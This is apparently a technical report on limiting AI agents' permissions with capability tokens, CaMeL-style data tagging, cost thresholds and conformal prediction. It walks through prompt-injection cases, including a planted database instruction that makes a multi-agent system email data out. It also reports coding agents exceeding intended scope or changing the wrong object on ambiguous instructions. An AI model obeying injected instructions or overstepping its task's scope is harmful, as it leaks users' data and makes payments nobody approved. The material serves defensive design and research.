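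Macaroons are access tokens for online services that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed to carry their own restrictions, called caveats. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose a payment service has a secret key K. It issues a macaroon with a random identifier and this signature:

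s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

The holder can then add caveats, using each signature as the key for the next:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee is Henderson")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount is at most $600")

The payment agent receives the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add another caveat before passing the macaroon on, but it cannot remove the $600 limit, because the macaroon would then need s₁ as its signature. When the agent requests a payment, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₂ and checks the request against every caveat, so it rejects a payment of $700.

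Every caveat must hold, so adding caveats intersects their limits, which is the sound use of intersection. The holder can add caveats without contacting the service. A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, for example that a manager has approved the payment. However, anyone who holds a macaroon can use it, so a thief can use a stolen one within its limits. The $600 caveat also applies to each request separately, so the service would have to track earlier payments to stop the agent from paying $600 twice.

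*AGENTCAP* (2026) uses signed tokens to apply attenuation to chains of agents. Its verifier checks every link in the chain, including whether anyone has revoked it, and rejects any delegation that would widen the authority. Each delegation also needs an explicit rule that allows that type of agent to delegate to the next.

### The invoice request as two subtasks

Suppose Henderson's invoice is for $1,000, and the company's billing record marks $600 of it as agreed. A system could handle "Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest" as follows:

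1. A planner reads the user's request and divides it into a payment and a dispute. It holds none of the four permissions.
2. An issuer, which is ordinary software, looks up what each subtask needs and creates the capabilities. It takes the $600 limit from the billing record.
3. The payment agent receives capabilities to read this invoice and to pay Henderson once, up to $600. It makes the payment, and the issuer revokes both capabilities.
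4. The dispute agent receives capabilities to read the invoice, read Henderson's contract and send email to Henderson's registered address. It writes about the remaining $400, and the issuer revokes its capabilities too.

The table compares the permissions that the agents hold at each stage.

| Stage | Separate agents | One agent with the union |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | All four |
| Payment | read_billing, make_payment | All four |
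| Dispute | read_billing, read_contract, send_external_email | All four |

The single agent has two unneeded permissions during the payment and one during the dispute. Throughout, it also holds both make_payment and send_external_email, a combination the company forbids and neither of the separate agents ever has. The separate agents' rights are also narrower than the permission names suggest, because each capability covers only one invoice, contract, payee or recipient.

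If Henderson's note now misleads the dispute agent, the agent can't make a payment because it lacks that capability. It can still do harm with the capabilities it has, for instance by conceding the $400 in its email.

### PAuth: deriving permissions from the request

*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that works out limits like the $600 from the wording of the task. The user signs the request text, and every server involved receives a copy. On each server, a language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts a "slice", which specifies the call that the server should expect, including its amounts and recipients.

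In the paper's example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is above $1,000. Chase's slice permits a transfer of one quarter of the balance to the card account. Citi supplies the balance in a signed "envelope" that records its source, so the agent cannot alter the figure. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300 but asks the user before making one of $301. A macaroon could not express this rule because its caveats contain values fixed at delegation.

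The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 unauthorized calls, which they made by changing amounts or recipients, calling tools the task did not need, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. Without asking the user, it completed 71 of the tasks as originally worded and all 100 after the researchers filled in missing details. The translation cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model.

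The perfect score against unauthorized calls is not very surprising, because once the translation is right, the server compares each call with an exact specification, and a call with a changed amount cannot match. The experiment mainly tests whether language models can translate clear requests. With no errors on 100 tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

PAuth could make a merged grant much safer, because even an agent with every permission could pay Henderson only the amount in the task. But the server would first need a figure for "the agreed part" or a record where it could look one up. The user would also have to approve the dispute letter, since PAuth treats text written by a language model as a value no server can verify. And the same agent would still be both paying and writing to Henderson, which the company's rule forbids.

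### CaMeL: attaching capabilities to data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) uses "capability" in a different sense. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quotes CaMeL's definition of capabilities as "tags assigned to each individual value". A tag records where a piece of data came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). It does not give an agent the right to use anything. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

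CaMeL also divides the work between two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools. A hidden instruction in Henderson's invoice therefore cannot add a payment to the program. It could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong bank account number, but a policy could use the tags to refuse any payment to an account number that came from an invoice.

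Researchers still use CaMeL as a standard defence to build on and compare against, but recent tests give little evidence of how well its tags work. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building tests of prompt injection, runs CaMeL with a default policy that allows every call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) runs it without policies, partly because any choice would have been arbitrary. In both cases, all the protection came from separating planning from reading. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that experts have to write CaMeL's policies by hand, with no automatic way to derive them.

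Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. In the invoice example, it might pay the $600 before a policy check blocks the email. Their extension checks the whole program before any tool runs and, if the program fails, sends it back to the privileged model for repair. It can also enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before a payment.

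### What separate agents pass to each other

Agents with separate permissions can still pass information to each other. Suppose the dispute agent agrees by email to settle the remaining $400 for $300, then tells the payment agent to pay the $300. Neither agent has exceeded its own permissions, but together they have negotiated and paid a settlement, which the company's rule was meant to prevent. In the example above, the order of the steps and the $600 limit prevent this, because the payment agent finishes before the dispute begins. They no longer prevent it if the planner can start another payment agent in response to the dispute agent's report.

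Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a related failure with three agents, each running CaMeL. A database agent could query a database, a notification agent could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator gave them both instructions. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. CaMeL kept this text away from the planning models of the database agent and the orchestrator. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and emailed the data out. The data leaked even though separate agents held the permissions to read the database and to send email.

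The researchers also proved that this weakness exists in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data. Some request will let that data influence an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to use one tool's result in the next call, which most useful agents allow.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels. Instructions travel in one and may not depend on the output of any tool. Data travels in the other, where the receiving agent's planning model cannot see it. To test this, they divided the tools in an existing benchmark among two to four specialised agents and an orchestrator, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

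| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column is the most relevant to splitting permissions. The agents already had separate tools, but more than a third of the attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded. The researchers don't report results for the same attacks on a single agent with all the tools, so the table does not show how much separating the tools helped. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, although the researchers caution that attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded against every leading model tested.

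The protection also makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of 112 tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Even multi-CaMeL does not check whether the data is correct. If someone falsifies the agreed amount in the billing record, the wrong figure can still reach the payment agent through the data channel. Stopping this would require a policy on payments, which the experiments did not include.

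### What the planner must get right

Capabilities enforce the planner's division of the work even if that division is wrong. If the planner takes "dispute the rest" to mean paying the rest under protest, the payment agent will receive a valid capability for the full $1,000. The planner may also overlook part of a request, as models sometimes did in Meng and colleagues' tests.

The planner is also a valuable target for attackers. If it derives the subtasks' macaroons itself, it must first hold broader ones that together grant at least the merged set of permissions. The invoice example avoids this by having an issuer grant the capabilities, and CaMeL reduces the risk by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. PAuth has no central planner, but it depends on every server's language model translating the task correctly and on users reading the task carefully before they sign it.

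Even a perfect planner could not split "Sort out the Henderson invoice" into the right subtasks, because the request has three candidate tasks and the user wants only one. If the system created an agent for each candidate, the payment agent would pay the invoice despite only a 0.3 probability that the user wants this. This could be worse than giving one agent the union of the permissions. A single agent might look at the invoice and work out what the user meant before acting, whereas the payment agent has instructions to pay. *Beyond OAuth* treats ambiguity as a separate problem, assumes that the task is clear by the time PAuth receives it, and suggests that the agent restate its interpretation for the user to confirm.

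### The cost of managing many small permissions

Someone has to choose each capability's limits, decide when it expires and revoke it if the task changes. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that agents can take too many different actions for anyone to list all the permitted ones, and that a chain of agents would need several nested tokens, which are burdensome to operate. Broader capabilities would be easier to manage but would lose much of the benefit of separate permissions. For example, Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for an entire email service still authorizes too much.

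Hardy's colleagues similarly worried that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage, but their capability-based systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other security and naming mechanisms. However, those systems used capabilities throughout. Hardy warned that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes brought more combined disadvantages than benefits. Most companies would have to mix the two, since their agents have to work with existing accounts and services. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that relies on capabilities from end to end, so there is little evidence of what a complete system would cost to run.

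Ibrahim and Li propose limiting which resources an agent can reach and reusing the organisation's existing rules. For example, an employee's assistant could inherit that employee's access to documents. This saves work, but on its own it only sets the agent's maximum access and doesn't fit permissions to the task. Macaroons make narrow tokens easy to create, but someone still has to choose the caveats that restrict them. Madden (2024) also lists practical reasons to avoid macaroons, including the lack of a standard and a main software library that is "not widely liked". PAuth automates the choice of limits for a few cents per task, but either each service has to install it or the organisation has to run a trusted intermediary.

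A company can also limit the extra work by splitting requests only when necessary. "Explain the Henderson invoice and send me last month's statement" contains two tasks, but if both only read billing records, using separate agents would add work without removing any permissions. The payment and dispute request is worth splitting because its merged set contains a combination of permissions that the company forbids.

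## How should the classifier's uncertainty determine what is granted?

A system should grant a permission when the probability that the task needs it is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful it would be to grant an unneeded permission or withhold a needed one. The intersection and union rules are the extremes of this approach. When every choice of what to grant has a high expected harm, asking the user is better than guessing. These calculations need accurate probabilities, which classifiers often don't provide. Conformal prediction can limit how often the true task is missing from the list of candidates even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but the limit holds only on average and only while new requests resemble old ones.

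### A threshold for each permission

Let q be the probability that the task needs a certain permission. For an ambiguous request, q is the sum of the probabilities of the candidate tasks that need it. Let C_over be the cost of granting the permission needlessly, and C_under the cost of withholding it when the task needs it. Granting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_over, and withholding has an expected cost of q × C_under. Granting is cheaper when

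(1 − q) × C_over < q × C_under

which rearranges to

q > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If an over-grant costs nine times as much as an under-grant, it is 0.9.

As over-grants become more harmful, the threshold approaches 1 and only the permissions that every candidate needs (q = 1) pass, which gives the intersection. As under-grants become more harmful, the threshold approaches 0 and every permission that any candidate needs passes, which gives the union. The harms don't have to be extreme. For "Sort out the Henderson invoice", any threshold from 0.3 to just under 1 gives the intersection, and any below 0.2 gives the union.

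By the same formula, a threshold of τ implies that an over-grant is τ/(1 − τ) times as harmful as an under-grant, so Noyan's threshold of 0.7 for high-risk permissions implies a ratio of about 2.3. A company that considers granting a needless payment permission ten times as harmful as withholding a needed one should set its threshold at 0.91.

C_over is an average, because most spare permissions do no harm. If an agent has a 1% chance of misusing a spare make_payment permission, and the misuse would cost 5,000, then C_over is 50. Few organisations have reliable figures for this, but a rough ratio is often enough, because an error in the ratio changes the decision only if it moves the threshold across q.

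### Why permissions need a joint decision

Suppose the over-grant costs for the Henderson message are 50 for make_payment, 20 for send_external_email and 1 for read_contract, and that failing to complete the task costs 5. Applying the threshold to each permission gives these decisions:

| Permission | q | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| make_payment | 0.3 | 50/55 ≈ 0.91 | Withhold |
| send_external_email | 0.2 | 20/25 = 0.80 | Withhold |
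| read_contract | 0.2 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | Grant |

The agent also gets read_billing, which every candidate needs. But read_contract is useless to it, because only the dispute requires the contract and the agent cannot dispute anything without sending an email. In the calculation, read_contract counted as preventing a failure on its own, but it can do so only in combination with send_external_email.

Separate decisions work when the costs add up, for example if each missing permission causes its own delay. The expected total is then the sum of the separate expected costs, even if tasks tend to need certain permissions together. When one missing permission is enough to ruin a task, the system has to compare whole sets:

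| Grant | Expected cost of over-grants | Expected cost of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| read_billing | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| read_billing, read_contract | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| The set for disputing | 16.8 | 1.5 | 18.3 |
| The set for paying | 35.0 | 1.0 | 36.0 |
| All four permissions | 51.8 | 0 | 51.8 |

With read_billing alone, the agent fails if the user wanted a payment or a dispute, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Adding read_contract leaves that risk unchanged and increases the expected loss by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With the union, the agent never fails, but the over-grants bring the expected loss to 0.7 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 51.8.

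Most of the 32,768 subsets of fifteen permissions can be ignored when comparing sets. Adding a permission that doesn't help to complete another candidate task only makes the grant worse, so the best grant is always either nothing or the combined permissions of some of the candidates. Three candidates produce at most eight options, including granting nothing. The Henderson message has only five, because the permission for explaining the invoice is already part of the other two sets.

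The intersection is the best choice here because a failure causes only a small loss. If that loss were above 84, the set for disputing would be best, and above about 117, granting all four permissions would be best. But all four include the pair that the company forbids, so the system should rule out forbidden combinations before it compares losses.

The same calculation applies to multi-label requests. Suppose a classifier assigns each task in "Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest" a separate probability of 0.99. Granting all four permissions then has an expected loss of 0.01 × (50 + 20 + 1) = 0.71, while granting only read_billing almost guarantees a failure. Granting the union is therefore the better choice, and the system can still divide it between two agents so that neither holds both permissions in the forbidden pair.

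### When a question costs less than a guess

If asking the user carries a penalty of 1 and the answer settles the task, the system can grant exactly the right set for a total penalty of 1, which is lower than the penalty for any grant in the table. Statisticians call the choice to ask instead of deciding a reject option. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow, who let a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty.

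In the simplest version, every wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the classifier should then decline when its highest probability is at most 1 − c. In the invoice example, asking a question is a fifth as bad as a failure, so c is 0.2 and the system should ask unless one task has a probability above 0.8. In the more general version, mistakes can have different penalties. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected penalty and declines if that penalty is higher than the penalty for declining.

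Access control needs the general version. Suppose a message has only two candidates, paying the invoice with a probability of 0.9 and explaining it with a probability of 0.1. The simple version grants make_payment, because 0.9 is above 0.8. But that grant has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5, five times the cost of a question. If p is the probability of a payment, the three options cost:

- 50 × (1 − p) to grant make_payment
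- 5 × p to grant only read_billing
- 1 to ask

The system should therefore grant make_payment without asking only if p is above 0.98, proceed with read_billing alone only if p is below 0.2, and ask the person otherwise. These thresholds assume the person answers correctly, an assumption discussed in a later section.

Companies may find it hard to measure a user's annoyance in the same units as a stolen payment. Franc and colleagues describe two methods that don't require this. The first limits the average loss on requests that the system handles without asking, and minimises the number of questions. The second limits the share of requests on which the system may ask, and minimises the loss on the others. They proved that both lead to the same procedure as Chow's, which is to ask when the expected loss is above some threshold. A company can therefore limit questions to one request in ten without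 having to assign a loss to each question.

Fleming and colleagues propose a different test for escalation. A language model estimates the risk of a task and its own uncertainty, and the system refers the task to a person if either exceeds a limit, in their example 8 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. A routine payment with a risk of 9 would always go to a person, however certain the model was. But a task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 would go through automatically, because each score is just below its limit. Using expected cost avoids this problem because it multiplies the chance of a mistake by the harm.

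### Choosing without probabilities

If the probabilities are too unreliable to use, the system can compare worst cases. The minimax rule chooses the grant whose highest possible cost is lowest. For the Henderson message, the costs are:

| Grant | If the task is to explain | If it is to pay | If it is to dispute | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_billing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The set for disputing | 21 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
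| The set for paying | 50 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| All four permissions | 71 | 21 | 50 | 71 |

Minimax selects read_billing. Granting nothing has the same worst case, but is never better and fails even if the user only wants an explanation. If the system can ask the user at a loss of 1, minimax selects asking instead.

The minimax regret rule chooses the grant with the smallest worst-case regret. A grant's regret for a given task is its loss minus the lowest loss that any grant could have achieved for that task. In this table the correct grant has zero loss for every task, so each regret equals the corresponding loss and the two rules choose the same grant.

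Minimax and minimax regret can disagree if even the correct grant has an expected loss. For example, a hidden instruction in Henderson's invoice could make the agent misuse make_payment even when the task is to pay. Suppose that the only candidate tasks are explaining and paying, and that granting make_payment has an expected loss of 3 in either case. Withholding it has a loss of 5 if the task is to pay and 0 if the task is to explain. The minimax choice is to grant the permission, because the largest possible loss is then 3 instead of 5. But withholding has a regret of at most 2 (5 − 3, if the task is to pay), while granting has a regret of 3 if the task is to explain, so the minimax regret choice is to withhold it.

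Neither rule always leads to withholding permissions. Suppose a hospital's booking system fails at night, and a repair agent cannot tell whether to restart the server or restore a backup. Both tasks need read_logs, and each needs one more permission. A needless restart_server causes a loss of 10, a needless restore_backup a loss of 50, and a failed repair a loss of 1,000. The worst-case loss is 1,000 if the agent is granted the intersection and 50 if it is granted the union. The union is therefore the cautious choice here, particularly if nobody is awake to answer a question.

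Like intersection and union, both rules work without probabilities, so they work only as well as the method used to choose the tasks on the list.

### Candidate lists with a known error rate

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a list that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. den Hengst, Wolter and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, applied it to chatbots that have to work out what a customer wants. For a permission system, the procedure would be:

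1. Collect n past requests with known tasks, leaving out any that the classifier saw in training.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true task. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the cut-off.
4. For a new request, list every task whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

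If C is the resulting list and t* is the true task, then

P(t* ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its true task is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when ranked with the old scores. The chance that it falls at or below the cut-off is therefore at least 1 − α. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor classifier produces longer lists, but they still contain the true task with probability at least 1 − α.

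With 99 past requests and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.75, the list includes every task with a probability of at least 0.25. For the Henderson message, those tasks are explaining and paying. With α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th score. If that score is 0.85, the list also includes disputing.

If the true task is on the list, the union of the listed tasks' permissions covers what the task needs, and the intersection grants no more than that. A conformal list contains the true task with probability at least 1 − α, so each guarantee holds with at least that probability. The guarantees don't limit how many unneeded permissions the union includes or how often the intersection stops the work. The system still has to check for an empty list before combining permissions.

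den Hengst and colleagues use the length of the list to decide what to do. If it contains one task, the chatbot proceeds. If it contains up to seven, the chatbot asks the customer to choose among them, and if it contains more, the chatbot asks for a rephrased request or hands over to a person. On a public set of banking requests with 77 possible intents, the researchers aimed for 97% coverage and achieved 98%. The list had a single entry for 73% of requests, the questions offered 2.8 options on average, and 4% of requests were too ambiguous to ask about. Real requests in Dutch from a bank were much harder. Even with a target of 90%, only 25% of the lists had a single entry, and 11% of the requests were too ambiguous.

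*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that if the system has only a list with guaranteed coverage, minimax over the list is the best policy for a decision-maker who wants a result that will hold with high probability. The guarantee covers the promised share of cases but does not limit the damage in the rest. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) considers expected losses instead, and concludes that the best action should also hedge against disasters outside the list. For example, if the list contains only "pay the invoice", minimax grants make_payment. If one such request in ten is really for an explanation, that grant has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, and asking a question would still have a lower one.

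### Guarantees for several tasks at once

For multi-label requests, conformal risk control replaces the question of whether the list contains the one true task with a measure of how much is missing. Suppose a classifier scores each permission separately and the system grants those that score at least λ. For each past request i, let L_i(λ) be the share of its needed permissions that the system would withhold. The system chooses the highest λ for which

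(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected share of needed permissions missing from a new grant is then at most α. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) gives the general formula, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) works through the multi-label case. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new request is missing every permission it needs. With 99 past requests and α = 0.05, the losses can total at most 4, such as four requests missing every needed permission or sixteen missing a quarter of them.

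On suitable data, the method keeps the average error within the chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) tested it on photographs that could each contain any of 80 kinds of object, with a limit of 10% on the average share of objects missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.96%.

If a task fails when any needed permission is missing, a limit on the average share of missing permissions can still let many requests fail. If every request needs four permissions and each failed request lacks only one, a 5% limit allows 20% of requests to fail. A developer can fix this by setting L_i to 1 if any needed permission is missing and 0 otherwise. The formula then limits the share of requests with an under-grant.

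*Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) describes a way to limit the number of wrong items in a list, which here would limit over-grants. But if the classifier cannot separate needed permissions from unneeded ones, no method of choosing a threshold can guarantee that it will both grant few unneeded permissions and withhold few needed ones. Noyan found no setting that met the limits for both.

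### How averages hide the difficult requests

These guarantees hold on average over requests. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that a system can cover easy requests more often than promised and difficult ones less often, and that an exact guarantee for each input is impossible without strong assumptions. If nine requests in ten are clear and the list always contains their true task, the system can miss the true task in every ambiguous request and still achieve 90% coverage. The choice between intersection and union matters most for ambiguous requests, so a company should check its coverage on them separately.

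Rare permissions create a similar problem. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, used conformal risk control to limit how often hidden instructions change the details of an agent's actions, such as the recipient of a payment. Fields of this kind, which they call targets, made up about 12% of all fields. If a system limits the average failure rate to 1%, and all the failures fall on targets, the rate for targets can reach

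0.01 / 0.12 ≈ 8%

In one of the study's tests, a system with a 10% limit on its average failure rate failed only 2.9% of the time overall, yet it let through every attack on a target field. The study concerns the contents of actions rather than the choice of permissions, but the same arithmetic applies. If make_payment accounts for 5% of decisions, a 1% limit on the average over-grant rate allows over-grants in up to 20% of payment decisions.

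The solution is to calibrate each important permission separately, which takes data. The lowest limit that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so the researchers had to pool them with other high-risk fields. The guarantee then applied only to the pool as a whole. Separate limits also prevented more legitimate work. Even when the system replaced suspicious values with trusted ones instead of stopping the action, agents completed 25.2% of tasks under separate limits, compared with 32.3% under a simpler threshold.

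A guarantee for one decision also weakens over a series of them. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that standard conformal methods cover individual predictions, not sequences. With a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error in ten grants is about 40% if the errors are independent, and up to 50% in the worst case. Keeping that chance to at most 5%, however the errors are related, means limiting the error rate of each decision to 0.5%, which requires at least 199 past requests.

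Finally, new requests have to resemble the old ones. If they don't, the expected loss can rise from α to as much as

α + TV(P, Q)

where P and Q are the distributions of old and new requests, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With a distance of 0.2, a 5% limit becomes a 25% limit. A company rarely knows this distance, and an attacker can increase it deliberately. Rahman and colleagues simulated attackers who avoided leaving the exact wording that the detector looked for. A threshold set on earlier attacks then failed on 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the average to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

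### Can the stated probabilities be trusted?

The cost calculations require a well-calibrated classifier, meaning one that is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8, for example. Suppose a classifier gives payment a probability of 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time when it does. The system would grant make_payment without asking, because 0.99 is above the threshold of 0.98. The calculated cost would be 0.5, but the actual cost would average 5.

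*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A permission system using this method would set a higher threshold for tasks about which the classifier is usually overconfident.

Language models vary widely in how well they judge their own accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability that each answer was right. Each model's score was the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Five models scored worse than this, and the worst,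 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer at 0.105. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a company cannot choose a task classifier on accuracy alone.

Overconfidence is a particular concern with small models, which companies may prefer as task classifiers because they are cheap. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better, so developers who can access these probabilities should use them instead of the model's stated confidence.

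More recently, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model on a much harder task. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry, then attempted 87 of them. About 71% of the time, a problem it solved had received a higher estimate than one it failed to solve, where chance would give 50%. Conformal prediction can use scores like these because it needs them only to rank likely answers above unlikely ones, whereas a cost threshold needs the estimates themselves to be accurate.

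A company can correct a classifier's probabilities by comparing them with its records. If payments with a score of 0.99 turn out to be correct 90% of the time, the system can replace 0.99 with 0.90. But extreme thresholds require many records. To be 95% confident that a classifier is right more than 98% of the time, a company would need 149 predictions with no errors.

### Requests outside the list

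Neither accurate probabilities nor a conformal list helps if the request matches no known task. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a classifier declines because the input fits several classes, from novelty rejection, where it declines because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Most ordinary classifiers learn only to tell the known classes apart, so they can detect ambiguity but not novelty. Detecting novelty takes a separate model or training examples of unfamiliar requests.

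The conformal chatbot illustrates the difference. When den Hengst and colleagues used its "too ambiguous" responses to detect unknown intents, the F1 score on one dataset was only 0.07. Tuning the settings with examples of unknown requests raised the score to 0.91, but those settings produce more and longer questions for ordinary customers.

Language models detect unfamiliar requests better than small trained classifiers. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with a version of RoBERTa trained on the task, using a public dataset with 150 known intents and 1,000 requests that match none of them. Haiku recognised 85.6% of the unknown requests and RoBERTa 58.1%. RoBERTa was more accurate on the known intents, scoring 96.0% to Haiku's 89.2%.

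Results from live systems are less encouraging. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested a small language model on 6,492 real messages to a commercial dialogue system. The model recognised 40% of the unknown requests before extra training and 70% afterwards. In both cases, only about half of the requests it flagged were actually unknown, so escalating all of them would produce roughly one unnecessary question for every useful one.

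Requests that match no known task lower a conformal list's true coverage if they go undetected. If a company calibrates its lists to 95% coverage using only requests with known tasks, and 6% of real requests match no task, the true coverage may be only 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 89%.

Adding the missing tasks to the table helps only if the classifier can recognise them. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 of the 150 intents and tested it on the other 75. It scored 0% because it could not output a label it had not learned. Haiku, which received the new list of intents in its instructions, scored 93.9% without any training. Even with a model like Haiku, the company would have to recalibrate, because its old requests contain no examples of the new tasks.

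## When should the system ask a person or a second checker?

A system should ask when the expected harm from acting on its best guess outweighs the drawbacks of asking, including the harm done by wrong answers. If a request is ambiguous, it should ask the user which task they meant rather than ask them to approve a single permission, because an approval reveals less about the task and people tend to approve without checking. In one test, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated checker stopped 89%. But automated checkers do badly when the request does not say what the agent may do.

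### Asking about the task or about a permission

If the task is "Sort out the Henderson invoice", the system could ask for clarification: "Do you want me to explain the invoice, pay it or dispute it?" It could also ask for approval: "May I make a payment?"

Information theory measures the difference. If the candidate tasks have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

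For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits. A correct answer to the clarifying question removes all of it, while a correct answer about the payment removes 0.88 bits on average. "Yes" would settle the task, but "no", which has a probability of 0.7, would leave the system unsure whether to explain the invoice or dispute it.

Asking the user to approve each of the three disputed permissions takes three prompts. The answers can combine in eight ways, only three of which match a task. A user who finds each permission harmless might approve both make_payment and send_external_email, a combination the company forbids. Approval is also ambiguous, since "yes" can mean "I want this paid" or "I don't mind".

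The system should ask for approval when the task is clear but the action needs someone's consent. If the accountant has plainly asked for a $50,000 payment, the system doesn't need to clarify the request, but a manager may still have to authorize it. Requests for clarification and approval can go to different people, because only the user knows what the message meant, but a manager or security officer may be the one entitled to accept the risk.

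The system cannot rely on the agent to notice that it should ask. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 instructions that varied in how clearly they stated the action, its target and how far its effects could spread. The agents ran without approval prompts. When they acted, they changed the wrong object or exceeded the intended scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Unclear targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong object. The agents were only slightly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would be far-reaching. CELLMATE is an exception because its designers had to build in a rule that it refuses requests that name no website.

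### Rules for passing a decision upward

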